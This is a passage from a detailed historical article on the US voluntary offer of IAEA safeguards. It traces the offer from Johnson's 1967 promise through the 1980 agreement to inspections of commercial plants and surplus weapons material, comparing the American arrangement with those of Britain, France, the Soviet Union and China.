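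The fear was reasonable, because the IAEA would rely partly on Euratom's inspectors. If Japan had to accept full IAEA inspections while West German plants had lighter ones, Japanese companies would be at a disadvantage against competitors in another non-nuclear-weapon state. American acceptance of inspections would not have changed that. By early 1975 Japan had obtained terms comparable to Euratom's in its own talks with the IAEA, and it ratified the treaty in June 1976.

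### Security, fuel and a new government in Bonn

West Germany also wanted assurances about its defence. In February 1968 Georg Duckwitz, a senior official in the foreign ministry, asked for a "solemn declaration" by the president that American forces would stay ready to defend Europe for as long as the allies wanted. Members could leave NATO from 1969, while the new treaty would last for 25 years, and Bonn feared that it might lose NATO's protection and still be barred from nuclear weapons. Washington was willing to reaffirm the North Atlantic Treaty when the new treaty was signed, but in May the West Germans said this would not be enough.

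Bonn was also worried about Articles 53 and 107 of the United Nations Charter, which contain exceptions for action against the enemy states of the Second World War. Moscow had used them to claim a right to intervene in West Germany. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 14146 From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State* records Bonn's complaint that talks with the Soviet Union in early 1969 had not produced entirely satisfactory results on this point. Bonn had not yet decided to sign the treaty when it made the complaint.

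On the day West Germany signed the treaty, Secretary of State William Rogers publicly assured Bonn that the UN Charter gave no right to intervene there unilaterally by force, and he reaffirmed the American security guarantees, according to the U.S. Department of State's *State Department Telegram 199360 to US Embassy Bonn* (1969). The West German note of the same day rested on the understanding that "NATO or an equivalent security system" would continue to protect the country. The English text is in *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020), published by IALANA, an association of lawyers opposed to nuclear weapons. In its 1973 memorandum, the government called NATO membership the "decisive" (*entscheidend*) guarantee of West German security, the same adjective it had used for the American inspection promise in 1969.

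Domestic politics probably explain the date of the West German signature better than any of these assurances. The offer did not persuade Chancellor Kiesinger's government to sign, although it had been public for almost two years when he left office. In January 1968 his finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, told Henry Kissinger that he would resign if the government signed, although he had softened by March. In April the American ambassador saw no clear majority in parliament for or against the treaty. The Social Democrats favoured it, Strauss's Bavarian party opposed it and the larger Christian Democratic party was divided. Brandt, a Social Democrat, became chancellor in October 1969 in a coalition without either conservative party, and his government signed about five weeks later. The offer may have helped Brandt to defend the treaty at home, since he had made it part of his minimum terms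 in 1967.

The Euratom countries' dependence on imported fuel gave them a further reason to reach a settlement. The treaty forbids its parties to supply nuclear material to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless that material is under the treaty's safeguards. The United States had agreed to supply Euratom until 1995. Belgium asked what would happen if the talks between Euratom and the IAEA failed. Britain replied that deliveries could continue during the treaty's negotiation period, and afterwards if the buyer was still negotiating in good faith. The Belgian foreign minister was not satisfied at first.

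American officials disagreed about how openly to use this pressure. The State Department and ACDA wanted a letter on fuel supply to mention the expectation of an agreement with the IAEA. The Atomic Energy Commission replied that this would make the fuel look conditional and "jeopardize rather than promote" European acceptance of the treaty. Rusk left the sentence out. But the treaty's rule on fuel remained, and the West German memorandum acknowledged that the rule would have blocked further deliveries without the transition period. The rule gave Euratom a practical reason to reach an agreement with the IAEA, whether or not American plants were inspected. There is less evidence that the rule hastened ratification afterwards.

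### Relying on a promise

Japan, West Germany and Italy all ratified the treaty before the IAEA could inspect anything under the American offer, so only the promise of inspections could have influenced their decisions. The IAEA's Board approved the agreement with the United States in September 1976, three months after Japan had ratified. The agreement took effect on 9 December 1980, more than five years after West Germany and Italy had ratified. Inspectors had been visiting a few American reactors since 1962, but under earlier and much narrower arrangements.

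Johnson had set this order, though he did not specify how many states had to be under safeguards first. The preamble to the 1980 agreement describes the offer as applying once safeguards "are being generally applied". On that reading, most of the other countries had to accept safeguards first, and the industrial states could not insist that American plants be inspected before they committed themselves.

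The reluctant states had some grounds for trusting the United States to keep its offer. Presidents Nixon and Ford both renewed it, although Johnson's speech did not bind them and he had left office eight days before Italy signed. By the time of the ratifications, the offer had therefore continued through a change of party. Italy, Japan and West Germany also helped to work out how it would apply, and in the talks of 1970 and 1971 they supported a plan to limit its cost to the IAEA. They would have had little reason to do so if they expected the United States to drop the offer.

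The holdouts' power to delay ratification gave Washington a reason to keep its word, since a treaty without the main industrial countries would have been worth much less. Switzerland, which signed the day before West Germany, said that it would not submit the treaty to parliament until enough countries had joined. But the holdouts could not stop the treaty from taking effect. It entered into force on 5 March 1970, little more than three months after West Germany had signed, when the Soviet Union and the United States both completed their ratifications. In 1968 ACDA had believed that the Soviet Union would not complete its ratification before West Germany did.

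The three governments gave up this leverage when they ratified before the United States had delivered on its offer. They could still complain, but they could no longer withhold their membership. They had waited years for satisfactory terms with the IAEA, and they could have waited for the American agreement too. Their decision not to wait is the best evidence that the offer mattered less to them than the IAEA terms. They may have had other reasons for haste. The first conference to review the treaty opened on 5 May 1975, three days after West Germany and Italy ratified, and they wanted to attend as full parties. They may also have trusted the American promise enough by then to see no need to wait.

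The offer was instrumental only in a modest sense. It removed a grievance that Bonn and Tokyo had stated publicly and would have found awkward to drop without getting something in return. The agreement with Euratom and Japan's comparable terms explain much more about why the two countries ratified the treaty. It is impossible to know whether West Germany would have signed without the offer, because no West German government ever had to decide on the treaty without it.

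### Where the offer had no effect

Romania wanted effective controls on both nuclear and non-nuclear states. In March 1968 American officials told its deputy foreign minister that the offer had reduced discrimination, but that Romania would be no safer even if the Soviet Union accepted inspections too. Romania ratified the treaty in February 1970, although the Soviet Union had not opened any facilities to inspection. This suggests that a government could demand equal inspections and then join without them, though Romania also faced other pressures as a member of the Warsaw Pact.

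The United States also used the offer to try to persuade India. In February 1968 it instructed Ambassador Chester Bowles to tell the Indian government that the American and British offers should allay fears of commercial discrimination. In April it made the same argument to Rikhi Jaipal, a foreign ministry official who personally sympathised with the treaty. But India's main objections were about weapons, and inspections of American power stations could not address them. Vikram Sarabhai, chairman of India's atomic energy commission, told Bowles that the treaty restricted what India could do with nuclear technology but put no limit on the nuclear powers' own forces. China could go on building its arsenal, and India would have no promise of help if China attacked.

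Prime Minister Indira Gandhi saw no advantage for India in joining and did not believe the security assurances that the United States and the Soviet Union were offering. On 18 April a cabinet committee decided against signing the treaty as it stood, and India has never joined. The American embassy attributed the committee's decision entirely to domestic politics.

Brazil's objections also had little to do with the offer. In April 1968 it sent other United Nations members a list of five defects in the draft treaty, none of which concerned inspections. It complained, among other things, that the nuclear powers had made no real commitment to disarm and that the obligations were unequal. It also wanted to keep the right to set off nuclear explosions for civil engineering. Rusk replied that he could not easily see the difference between an explosive that could move a mountain and one that could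 remove a city. A Brazilian ambassador said that his country's National Security Council did not want to accept a "technological freeze" for 25 years.

Brazil and West Germany both called the treaty discriminatory, but for different reasons. West Germany feared that its companies would be at a disadvantage against American competitors, and the offer addressed that concern. Brazil objected to a permanent difference in what states were allowed to build. The offer left that difference in place, and Brazil stayed out of the treaty until 1998.

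## How the offer became an agreement and how the agreement works

Johnson had offered to open the whole American civil nuclear industry to inspection, but the IAEA could not afford to inspect it all. In 1970 and 1971 the agency's Safeguards Committee was writing the model agreement for the non-nuclear-weapon states, and paying for the extra inspections was one of the hardest subjects it dealt with. The United States and Britain together had as many eligible plants as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined. Full safeguards at all the American and British plants would have doubled the safeguards budget, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. The IAEA's members would have shared that cost, including the countries that had demanded equal treatment.

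### Australia's compromise

A group of non-nuclear-weapon states led by Australia proposed a cheaper way to meet the same objective. The IAEA would carry out full inspections only at American and British plants that were of advanced design or sensitive in international competition. All other eligible plants would receive less than full inspection. Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed the plan.

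Their support suggests that the countries that had complained most about unequal inspections cared about only a limited number of plants. A Japanese company did not lose orders when an ordinary power station in Ohio went uninspected, but it might if an American competitor could develop a new type of fuel without outsiders in the factory.

According to von Baeckmann, the suggestion at the time was that the IAEA should spend between a fifth and a third of the effort that full safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states would have required. If full safeguards would have doubled the budget, the compromise would have added roughly 20 to 33 per cent. The IAEA's actual effort never reached the suggested level.

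The saving came from inspecting fewer plants, since the plants that Australia wanted inspected could be the most expensive to inspect. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979), which concerns the British agreement, gives examples of the inspection effort required. A power station with graphite reactors would take 48 days of IAEA inspectors' time a year. A plant making fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium would take 500, and a plant reprocessing fuel from fast reactors, then an advanced technology, would take 630, about 13 times as many as the power station.

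The compromise also left American companies less likely to be inspected than their foreign competitors. A West German fuel manufacturer was certain to be inspected, while an American one only might be.

### Thirteen years from speech to agreement

The agreement took effect on 9 December 1980, thirteen years and a week after Johnson's speech. At first there was no model to work from, because the Safeguards Committee did not finish until March 1971. Austria and Finland then negotiated the first agreements under the treaty, and the drafters of the American and British agreements drew on them. Johnson had also promised to accept inspections only when safeguards applied to other countries, and Japan and the Euratom states were still negotiating their terms. By 1976 several major industrial countries had concluded agreements, and von Baeckmann writes that "the time had come to honour the promises".

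The IAEA's Board approved the American text by consensus on 17 September 1976. The agency's Director General told the Board that he would follow Australia's criteria in choosing plants and would take account of the need to avoid discrimination among American companies. The agreement includes only the second commitment, so the IAEA may legally choose any plant on the American list, however old or ordinary.

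The United States and the IAEA signed the agreement in Vienna on 18 November 1977, and the Senate received it on 9 February 1978. In *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement*, Carter (1978) asked senators to act "at an early date". He said the agreement would encourage more countries to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would fulfil a long-standing commitment.

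The Senate spent almost 29 months on the agreement. Its report *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (1979), published that May, analyzes the agreement and its negotiation. The 196-page *IAEA safeguards agreement* (1979) contains the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' hearing of 22 June, and *U.S.-IAEA treaty* (1980) contains the committee's hearing of 11 December.

This delay more likely came from a lack of urgency than from strong opposition, because the Senate gave its consent unanimously on 2 July 1980. West Germany, Italy and Japan had all ratified the treaty before the agreement reached the Senate, so a slow vote no longer put their membership at risk. Senators also had domestic questions to settle, judging by the understandings they attached to their consent.

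One understanding required the president to set up a mechanism for government departments to manage the agreement together. This became a steering group chaired by the State Department, with one subgroup to monitor how the agreement was working and another to negotiate details with the IAEA. The resolution also requires the executive to send Congress certain notifications and explanations, which gave Congress a continuing role in an arrangement that Johnson had announced on his own authority. Trump passed this duty to the secretary of state in *Delegation of Authority to Submit to the Congress the Notifications and Explanations*.

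Carter ratified the agreement on 31 July 1980. It took effect when the IAEA received written notice that the United States had met its own legal requirements. The United States then gave the agency a list of more than 200 plants.

### Who chooses the plants

Under Article 1, the United States agrees to permit safeguards on the nuclear material in all its facilities, "excluding only those facilities associated with activities with direct national security significance". The wording closely follows Johnson's. The definition of a facility includes reactors, fuel factories, reprocessing plants, separate storage sites and enrichment (isotope separation) plants. The agreement exempts mines and ore processing but has no general exemption for enrichment plants, although the Americans had told Britain in 1967 that they would keep those plants closed to inspectors.

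The United States draws up the list of eligible plants and may add or remove plants "as it deems appropriate". Article 2 gives the IAEA the right to choose from the list. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation describes each side as having sole authority over its own step. The IAEA can therefore inspect only listed plants, but Washington cannot direct inspectors to the best-run ones among them.

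The IAEA has a right to apply safeguards but, as von Baeckmann points out, no obligation to do so, so it could comply with the agreement while inspecting nothing. This helped an agency short of money, but the agreement could not guarantee the foreign manufacturers any particular amount of inspection in the United States.

The agreement also had to be fair to competing American companies. If the IAEA inspected one American fuel manufacturer every year but not its American competitors, that company would suffer the disadvantage that West German companies had feared. Article 2 therefore requires the IAEA to take account of the US government's duty to avoid discriminating between "similarly situated" American companies. The text does not define the phrase, and the two sides have to agree on how to apply it. Von Baeckmann says the usual solution is to rotate inspections among comparable plants.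 Under Article 80, the US government can also ask for talks if it thinks inspections are concentrated too heavily on particular plants.

Article 3 is the most important article for what the offer was supposed to demonstrate. It requires the IAEA to use the same procedures in an American plant as it uses on similar material in a similar plant in a non-nuclear-weapon state. A more lenient inspection at an American fuel factory would not have shown how heavy the burden was on a Japanese one. Because of this requirement, many of the technical provisions repeat the model agreement unchanged.

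The same reasoning applies to the limits on routine inspection. The agreement counts a year of one inspector's work as 300 days and allows a sixth of that, or 50 inspector-days a year, for a power reactor. This is more than three times what the IAEA typically used in the mid-1980s. For a factory making low-enriched fuel, the limit depends on how much material it handles:

maximum inspector-days a year = 100 + 0.4 × E

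E is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is greater, measured in "effective kilograms". For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, this unit is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so material closer to weapons grade counts for much more. A factory that processes 500 tonnes of uranium a year at 3 per cent enrichment handles 500,000 × 0.03², or 450 effective kilograms. Its limit is 100 + 180, or 280 inspector-days. For plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, a separate rule sets a limit of at least 450 inspector-days.

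Each side pays its own costs. The IAEA also pays for any additional measurements or samples its inspectors request, and for extraordinary expenses it has agreed to beforehand. American companies still pay the ordinary costs of preparing records and receiving inspectors, as their foreign competitors do. The preamble says the IAEA should spend no more on the agreement than its purpose requires, which gave the Australian approach some textual support.

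### The 1977 protocol

Australia and several other countries had also asked that every eligible American plant share the burden of safeguards, including those that the IAEA did not inspect. Further talks produced a plan under which these plants would submit design information, let inspectors verify it, keep accounts of their nuclear material and send reports to the IAEA. The agency feared that paperwork from the whole American industry would overwhelm its staff.

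The negotiators solved this by letting the IAEA make a second selection. From the plants it is not fully inspecting, it may choose any number, from none to all, to report under a protocol attached to the agreement. The agreement thus lets the IAEA impose some burden on these plants where it finds this useful, rather than imposing one on every plant, as had been demanded.

A plant under the protocol does much the same paperwork as an inspected one. It describes its layout and how nuclear material moves through it. The United States reports each month's changes in the plant's stock within 30 days of the month's end, and sends a full balance within 30 days of each physical stocktaking. Inspectors may visit with at least a week's notice to check the design information, or for other purposes that Washington accepts. But they make no routine inspections, so the IAEA has no regular measurements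 of its own to compare with the operator's figures.

Under the protocol, a manufacturer still has to keep accounts in the IAEA's format, but inspectors do not come regularly to weigh and sample its uranium. This removes much of what made inspection unwelcome. The protocol therefore equalised the administrative burden more than the intrusion from inspections.

The protocol was also meant to prepare plants for inspection. It describes the design information as submitted "in anticipation of the application of safeguards" and the detailed arrangements as transitional. If the IAEA later selects a plant for full inspection, these arrangements carry over as far as they fit. A plant can also continue to report under the protocol after inspections end.

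### One reactor from listing to removal

Suppose an American utility applies for a licence to build a light-water reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates commercial nuclear plants, nominates the planned reactor for the eligible list. Federal agencies then decide whether it is associated with activities of direct national security significance. If they decide it is not, the State Department sends the updated list to Congress and, if Congress does not object, to the IAEA. Even after the reactor is listed, the IAEA may never inspect it. NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards* describes these steps and most of those that follow.

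The IAEA might be interested in the reactor because it has a new design that other countries plan to buy. The NRC gives three typical reasons for selection:

- The plant takes part in international commerce.
- Inspecting it would help the IAEA improve its work in other countries.
- The US government has asked for safeguards there to serve a non-proliferation aim.

Before choosing a reactor, the IAEA discusses it with the US government and usually receives some preliminary information to check that inspections there would serve their purpose. The US government can therefore influence a choice that formally belongs to the IAEA.

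If the IAEA selects a reactor on 10 March, for example, the United States has 45 days, until 24 April, to submit the design information. By 30 April, it must also report all the nuclear material at the plant as of 31 March. The utility works with the NRC on a questionnaire about the plant's layout, the flow of nuclear material and the accounting methods. The questionnaire excludes classified information. Federal agencies decide case by case how to provide commercial secrets that the IAEA needs.

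The agreement protects secret designs and processes in several ways. The IAEA may have to examine particularly sensitive designs on American premises, without taking a copy away. In a fuel factory, the United States can ask for a separate accounting area around a secret step in the process, so that inspectors can concentrate on what enters and leaves it. The United States can also reject inspectors, but if it rejects so many that it would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the IAEA's Board.

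American officials shared some of the worries of the companies that had resisted the treaty in 1967. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a summary from DTIRP, a Defense Department programme that deals with treaty inspections, calls the loss of classified and proprietary information the main American security concern. The agreement's protections largely repeat those in the model, so foreign companies could claim most of them too.

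Inspections can start before the IAEA and the US government have settled every detail. The IAEA first makes ad hoc inspections, with at least a week's notice, to check the initial report. Meanwhile, it proposes safeguards similar to those it uses at comparable reactors abroad. It discusses with the government and the utility where to put cameras, other equipment, and the inspectors' office and storage cabinets. Once the system has been tested, the IAEA and the government sign a "facility attachment" that sets out the arrangements. Under the agreement, both sides are to try to finish within 90 days of the reactor's selection.

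Routine inspections then begin. For a reactor using low-enriched fuel, the IAEA normally gives a week's notice, including the inspectors' names and the dates of the visit. Plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium may get only 24 hours. NRC staff attend, and the utility provides escorts and records. The inspectors hold an opening meeting to explain what they want to do, and usually review the visit with the operator before they leave.

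On a routine visit, IAEA inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" and look at the plant's records. They may not operate equipment or give orders to staff, so they have to ask the operator to move anything they need moved. The agreement allows the IAEA to make some routine inspections without warning, but the agency must consider the plant's operating schedule. According to NRC's *International Safeguards*, visits are announced unless the approach agreed for the plant provides otherwise. The US government can also conceal sensitive equipment or information during a visit. If it does, the utility must make a reasonable effort to help the inspectors get the necessary data in another way.

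If the count of fuel assemblies does not match the books, and the United States believes that more material may be missing than an agreed limit allows, it must send the IAEA a special report without delay. The IAEA can seek a special inspection if it finds the American explanations inadequate, but it needs American agreement to go beyond the usual places. The Board or arbitrators can settle a dispute over access, and the Board can call on the United States to act at once in an urgent case.

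The IAEA can choose to stop inspecting a reactor and select another plant instead. The utility has no say in this decision, and the reactor stays on the eligible list, so inspectors could return. The agency may also ask the utility to keep reporting on the reactor under the protocol.

The United States can also remove nuclear material while the reactor remains under inspection. If it intends to send fuel somewhere not on the eligible list, Article 12 requires it to notify the IAEA in advance. The IAEA cannot refuse the transfer, and safeguards on the fuel end when it leaves.

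Article 34 goes further and lets the United States take the whole reactor off the list without giving a reason. It must normally give advance notice stating the date and the amount and composition of the material inside, but it may skip the advance notice in "exceptional circumstances."

The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation describes removing a plant from the list as a right to be used if the plant becomes associated with activities of direct national security significance. The phrase "as it deems appropriate" could be read more broadly. But in Article 1 the United States undertakes to permit safeguards at every plant without such an association, and removing a reactor merely to spare its owner trouble would be hard to reconcile with that. The IAEA would find it difficult to prove that this had happened, since the United States makes the security judgement and need not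 explain it.

### What the IAEA can conclude

Under Article 28, inspectors in the United States aim to detect in time any withdrawal that breaks the agreement's terms and involves significant quantities of material under safeguards at a selected plant. This is a much weaker test than the one in a non-nuclear-weapon state, where inspectors look for diversion to a prohibited purpose. The agreement allows so many withdrawals that relatively few would count as violations.

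If ten spent fuel assemblies disappeared from the imagined reactor and the United States had neither notified the IAEA nor recorded a shipment, the IAEA could report a breach. If the United States had announced that it was sending the same ten assemblies to a weapons plant, there would be no breach, because the agreement places no limit on how the country uses its nuclear material.

The agreement demands less on military use than the agreements of 1962 and 1964, which had ruled it out. Article 22 limits the effect of this difference. It provides for suspending safeguards under the older agreements, on condition that the IAEA always safeguards at least as much material of equivalent composition under the new one. The detailed arrangements must also reflect the promises made in the earlier agreements.

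The rules on moving material leave another gap. Article 12 requires advance notice only when material from an inspected plant goes to a place that is not on the eligible list. Fuel could go first to a listed plant that the IAEA had not selected, where safeguards would no longer apply to it. The IAEA would see an ordinary shipment in the reactor's accounts. On a literal reading, the United States could then send the fuel to a weapons site without giving notice under Article 12. Nothing suggests that the drafters intended this route, and the United States had little reason to use it because it could withdraw the fuel openly.

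In its technical conclusion, the IAEA states how much material was unaccounted for in each accounting area of an inspected plant over a given period, and how accurate the measurements were. From this the agency can conclude that safeguarded material at the reactor stayed there, except for any that the United States removed as the agreement allows. It cannot conclude that the United States makes no weapons, or that its civil industry supplies nothing to the military, because most of that industry is not inspected and the military plants are outside the agreement.

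These limits did little harm to the offer's original purpose. According to the preamble, the United States accepted safeguards to show other countries that they "would not be placed at a commercial disadvantage". For this purpose, inspectors had to visit American factories and cause the same inconvenience there as elsewhere. The wording of their conclusions made little difference to a competitor. Von Baeckmann thought the conclusions might become more important if the nuclear powers agreed to limit their arsenals. Inspectors could then verify that civil material was not being used in weapons, but only if safeguards covered all civil material and states gave up the freedom to withdraw it for military use.

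The agreement creates real obligations. If the United States blocked inspections at a selected plant, the Board could find it in non-compliance and use the measures in the IAEA's statute. But a government that wanted inspectors out could more easily remove the plant from the list. The United States could also leave the agreement without leaving the treaty. Either side may ask for changes to keep the agreement true to its original purpose, and if they cannot agree, either may end it with six months' notice.

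### How other countries' agreements compare

The other four nuclear-weapon states eventually made their own agreements with the IAEA. All these agreements let the state withdraw material from safeguards, so none gives the assurance that a comprehensive safeguards agreement gives in a non-nuclear-weapon state. They differ mainly in how much of the state's civil nuclear industry they cover.

| Agreement | In force | What it opens to the IAEA | Where safeguards apply | Can the state freely withdraw material? |
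|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive (non-nuclear-weapon states) | Date varies by state | All material in all peaceful nuclear activities | All of that material | No, only on limited grounds |
| Britain | 14 August 1978 | All civil plants, with national security exclusions | Plants the IAEA chooses from a British list | Yes, with notice |
| United States | 9 December 1980 | All plants except those with direct national security significance | Plants the IAEA chooses from an American list | Yes, usually with notice |
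| France | September 1981 | Material that France designates | A selection of the plants holding it | Yes, with notice |
| Soviet Union | June 1985 | Some power stations and research reactors | Plants the IAEA chooses from a Soviet list | Yes, with notice |
| China | 18 September 1989 | Some civil plants | Plants the IAEA chooses from those offered | Yes, with notice |

Britain's agreement is the closest to the American one, though its security exclusion is slightly broader on paper. According to the UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017), the agreement covers all civil material "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only", without the word "direct" that narrowed the exclusion in Johnson's offer. Von Baeckmann treats the two exclusions as equivalent, and in both countries the government decides what falls under them.

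British plants already had regular international inspectors. Britain joined the European Community in 1973, and Hansard (1983) records a minister's statement that all its civil nuclear installations had been under Euratom safeguards since that January. The IAEA therefore had to work with Euratom. At the most sensitive sites, such as enrichment and reprocessing plants, the two organisations planned to send joint teams that would share data but draw separate conclusions. The European Commission expected this to produce the same practical results in Britain as in the Community's non-nuclear-weapon states. A British manufacturer could expect Euratom's inspectors even if the IAEA never selected its plant, whereas an American manufacturer whose plant was not selected had no international inspectors.

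Britain also had more paperwork. The Commission's plan called for a facility attachment for every plant on the British list, or for each part of a plant. The United States has to negotiate one only after the IAEA selects a plant for inspection. When Britain left Euratom, it needed a new agreement, which took effect on 31 December 2020, when the old one ended, according to the IAEA.

Von Baeckmann also notes that the British and French agreements refer to the IAEA's right and obligation to ensure that safeguards are applied, while the American and Soviet ones mention only a right. In practice the IAEA inspected only a fraction of the eligible plants in all four countries.

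France had not joined the treaty when it finished negotiating its safeguards agreement in July 1978, and it had made no promise like Johnson's. Its agreement covers only the material that France chooses to designate, whereas the American agreement makes a plant eligible unless the government finds a security reason to exclude it. France could therefore keep a commercial fuel plant closed to IAEA inspectors without claiming that the plant had anything to do with defence.

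The Soviet Union signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in February 1985, after refusing for two decades to accept inspectors at its own civil plants. It opened only some of its power stations and research reactors, from a list it drew up itself. The agreement especially emphasizes developing better inspection methods, and access to a modern Soviet reactor could help with that. Later that year China announced that it would offer some of its civil plants, and it signed the agreement published in the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989). Like France, it had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

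The Soviet agreement would have done little for the manufacturers who had complained in 1967, because the Soviet list contained no fuel factories.

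## What was inspected in the United States, from 1981 to today

In early 1981 the IAEA made its first selection from the US list of more than 200 eligible facilities, choosing two working power reactors and one commercial fuel plant. Inspectors made ad hoc visits while the IAEA and the United States negotiated the facility attachments, which took effect in early 1982, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. The IAEA then made its first selections under the 1977 protocol, and two more fuel plants had to start sending it reports.

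In August 1981 the IAEA also selected a closed government research reactor that had plutonium in storage. It did so because the United States and the IAEA had an older obligation to keep two kilograms of plutonium under safeguards, not because of commercial competition.

### Rotation among commercial plants

Until 1988 the IAEA chose a different fuel plant and two different power reactors about every two years, and stopped inspecting the previous ones. By the end of 1984 it had selected every American commercial plant that made fuel for power reactors, under either the agreement or the protocol. These plants worried foreign manufacturers most, but the IAEA fully inspected only one at a time. Each of the others was sending reports, waiting to be inspected or no longer being inspected.

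A utility was much less likely to see an inspector. NRC figures show that the IAEA inspected thirteen commercially licensed facilities between 1980 and 2005:

- six power reactors
- five plants making low-enriched fuel
- two projects to dilute highly enriched uranium

Another NRC page gives the total as twelve. The NRC's 2018 list of eligible facilities has 113 entries for operating and closed power reactors, so about one in twenty American power reactors has ever been inspected by the IAEA.

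### The Portsmouth enrichment plant

In 1983 the United States opened an enrichment plant to inspection, although it had earlier planned to keep such plants closed. It added the Department of Energy's Portsmouth Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant in Ohio to the eligible list in July, and the IAEA selected the plant in August.

A centrifuge plant spins uranium gas in many fast rotors, each of which slightly raises the share of uranium-235. Pipes connect the centrifuges in groups called cascades. An operator who wanted weapons-grade uranium could rearrange the pipes or send enriched gas through the cascades again. Inspectors who measured only the cylinders entering and leaving the building might not notice.

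Inspectors can guard against this by checking the pipes in the cascade halls, but the halls also contain the technology that Washington had wanted to protect. At Portsmouth, inspectors could enter the halls unannounced, but only a limited number of times. Surprise visits gave the operator little chance to hide a change in the pipework, and the limit reduced what inspectors could learn about the machines. Power reactors normally received a week's notice, so in this respect the United States accepted stricter inspection at Portsmouth than at its power reactors.

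The inspections lasted less than two years. The Department of Energy cancelled the centrifuge project in June 1985. After the nuclear material left the plant in July, the United States removed the plant from the list of eligible facilities. The inspections showed that the United States would let inspectors into an enrichment plant, but they were too brief to show how the arrangement would have worked over years of commercial production.

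### Inspectors' time in 1986

In 1986 IAEA inspectors spent about 900 days in the four nuclear-weapon states that then had agreements, and about 7,400 in non-nuclear-weapon states, according to von Baeckmann. The nuclear-weapon states' share was therefore:

900 ÷ (900 + 7,400) = 10.8 per cent

The voluntary offers account for only part of this share. The IAEA spent much of that time on facilities it had selected because of obligations under other agreements, such as the one covering the two kilograms of plutonium in the United States.

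Von Baeckmann gives no separate figure for the United States, but reports that the IAEA inspected two power reactors and one fuel plant there that year. At typical mid-1980s rates, a reactor took 14 to 16 days of inspection and a fuel plant 70 to 200, so the three American plants would have needed roughly 100 to 230 days, or 1 to 3 per cent of inspectors' time worldwide.

The lowest level suggested in the early 1970s was a fifth of full safeguards. On the 1986 figures, that would have meant almost 1,500 days of inspection for the United States and Britain, whereas the IAEA spent 900 days in four countries.

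These percentages measure inspectors' time, not how much of a country's nuclear industry was open to inspection. A single enrichment or plutonium plant can take more time to inspect than several reactors. The American share was even smaller by number of facilities, since three plants were at most 1.5 per cent of those eligible.

The percentages are also a poor measure of the burden on an individual company, because an American fuel manufacturer whose turn had come for inspection had to accept the same procedures as a West German one.

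### Training and new techniques

The IAEA also used inspections in the nuclear-weapon states to train inspectors and try out methods. Von Baeckmann says this took up part of the inspection time at the American fuel plant, a British enrichment plant and a very modern Soviet power reactor, which he describes as good places for it.

His best example comes from Britain's centrifuge enrichment plant, where the IAEA developed a "yes/no" measurement to check whether the gas in a pipe contained highly enriched uranium. Inspectors could thus rule out the most worrying misuse of the plant without measuring the exact enrichment, which the operator might want to keep confidential.

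The IAEA also gained experience by negotiating facility attachments and handling reports on large stocks of nuclear material. Von Baeckmann does not say how many inspectors trained in the United States or which methods came from there. American plants probably helped, since they were large and the IAEA could choose among many types, but how much they helped is uncertain.

### From commercial plants to surplus weapons material

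The IAEA ended its rotation among commercial plants for lack of money. In 1988 von Baeckmann reported suggestions that the IAEA cut its work in the nuclear-weapon states even further. According to DTIRP, budget constraints kept the agency from selecting any American facilities from 1990 to 1993.

Inspecting all nuclear material in the five nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan and Israel would have been far beyond the IAEA's means. *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Hibbs, 2013) cites a 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimate that it would have taken 35,000 person-days a year at about 875 locations. The IAEA's existing inspections needed 8,200 person-days a year.

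Inspections in the United States resumed in 1994 for a different purpose. In September 1993 President Clinton had announced that the country would place nuclear material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards. He wanted to show that the United States was dismantling weapons and did not intend to reverse the process.

The 1980 agreement's rules on listing, selection and inspection could cover a storage site as well as a power station, so the United States and the IAEA did not need a new treaty.

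In March 1995 Clinton declared 200 tons of plutonium and highly enriched uranium surplus and said the material would never again go into a nuclear weapon. In September 1997 his energy secretary, Federico Peña, offered 52 tons for inspection, according to the Department of Energy's *Interagency Review of the Nonproliferation Implications of Alternative Tritium Production Technologies* (1998). This was about a quarter of the amount declared surplus, and the IAEA did not necessarily inspect all 52 tons.

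By the mid-2000s, inspectors were visiting four sites every month:

| Site | Material under safeguards |
|---|---|
| Y-12 plant, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Highly enriched uranium |
| Hanford, Washington | Plutonium |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Highly enriched uranium |
| BWX plant, Lynchburg, Virginia | Highly enriched uranium brought from Kazakhstan in 1994 |

Three of the four belonged to the Department of Energy. The Lynchburg plant was commercial, but inspectors went there because of the uranium brought from Kazakhstan in Project Sapphire.

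The IAEA also checked the dilution of highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel. This gives a stronger assurance than monitoring the uranium in storage, because a government would have to enrich the diluted uranium again before using it in a weapon. Stored plutonium or highly enriched uranium remains usable in weapons, and only Clinton's promise prevented the United States from openly withdrawing it.

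The United States paid for these inspections, although under the agreement each side normally bears its own costs. During Mohamed ElBaradei's twelve years as director general, which ended in 2009, Hibbs repeatedly asked the IAEA about its policy on extra inspections in the nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA always answered that it would add them only for a specific benefit, or if a member state was willing to pay.

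This policy gave the US government more influence over the choice of sites than the agreement suggests. The IAEA still formally selected the sites, but it had little money of its own for inspections in the United States, and the US government offered to pay for particular ones.

The new inspections supported disarmament but did almost nothing for the manufacturers who had complained in 1967. Monthly visits to a plutonium store at Hanford, for example, gave a Japanese fuel company no commercial protection. According to the Department of Energy, by 1998 the IAEA was not inspecting any American commercial power reactors.

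### The Additional Protocol

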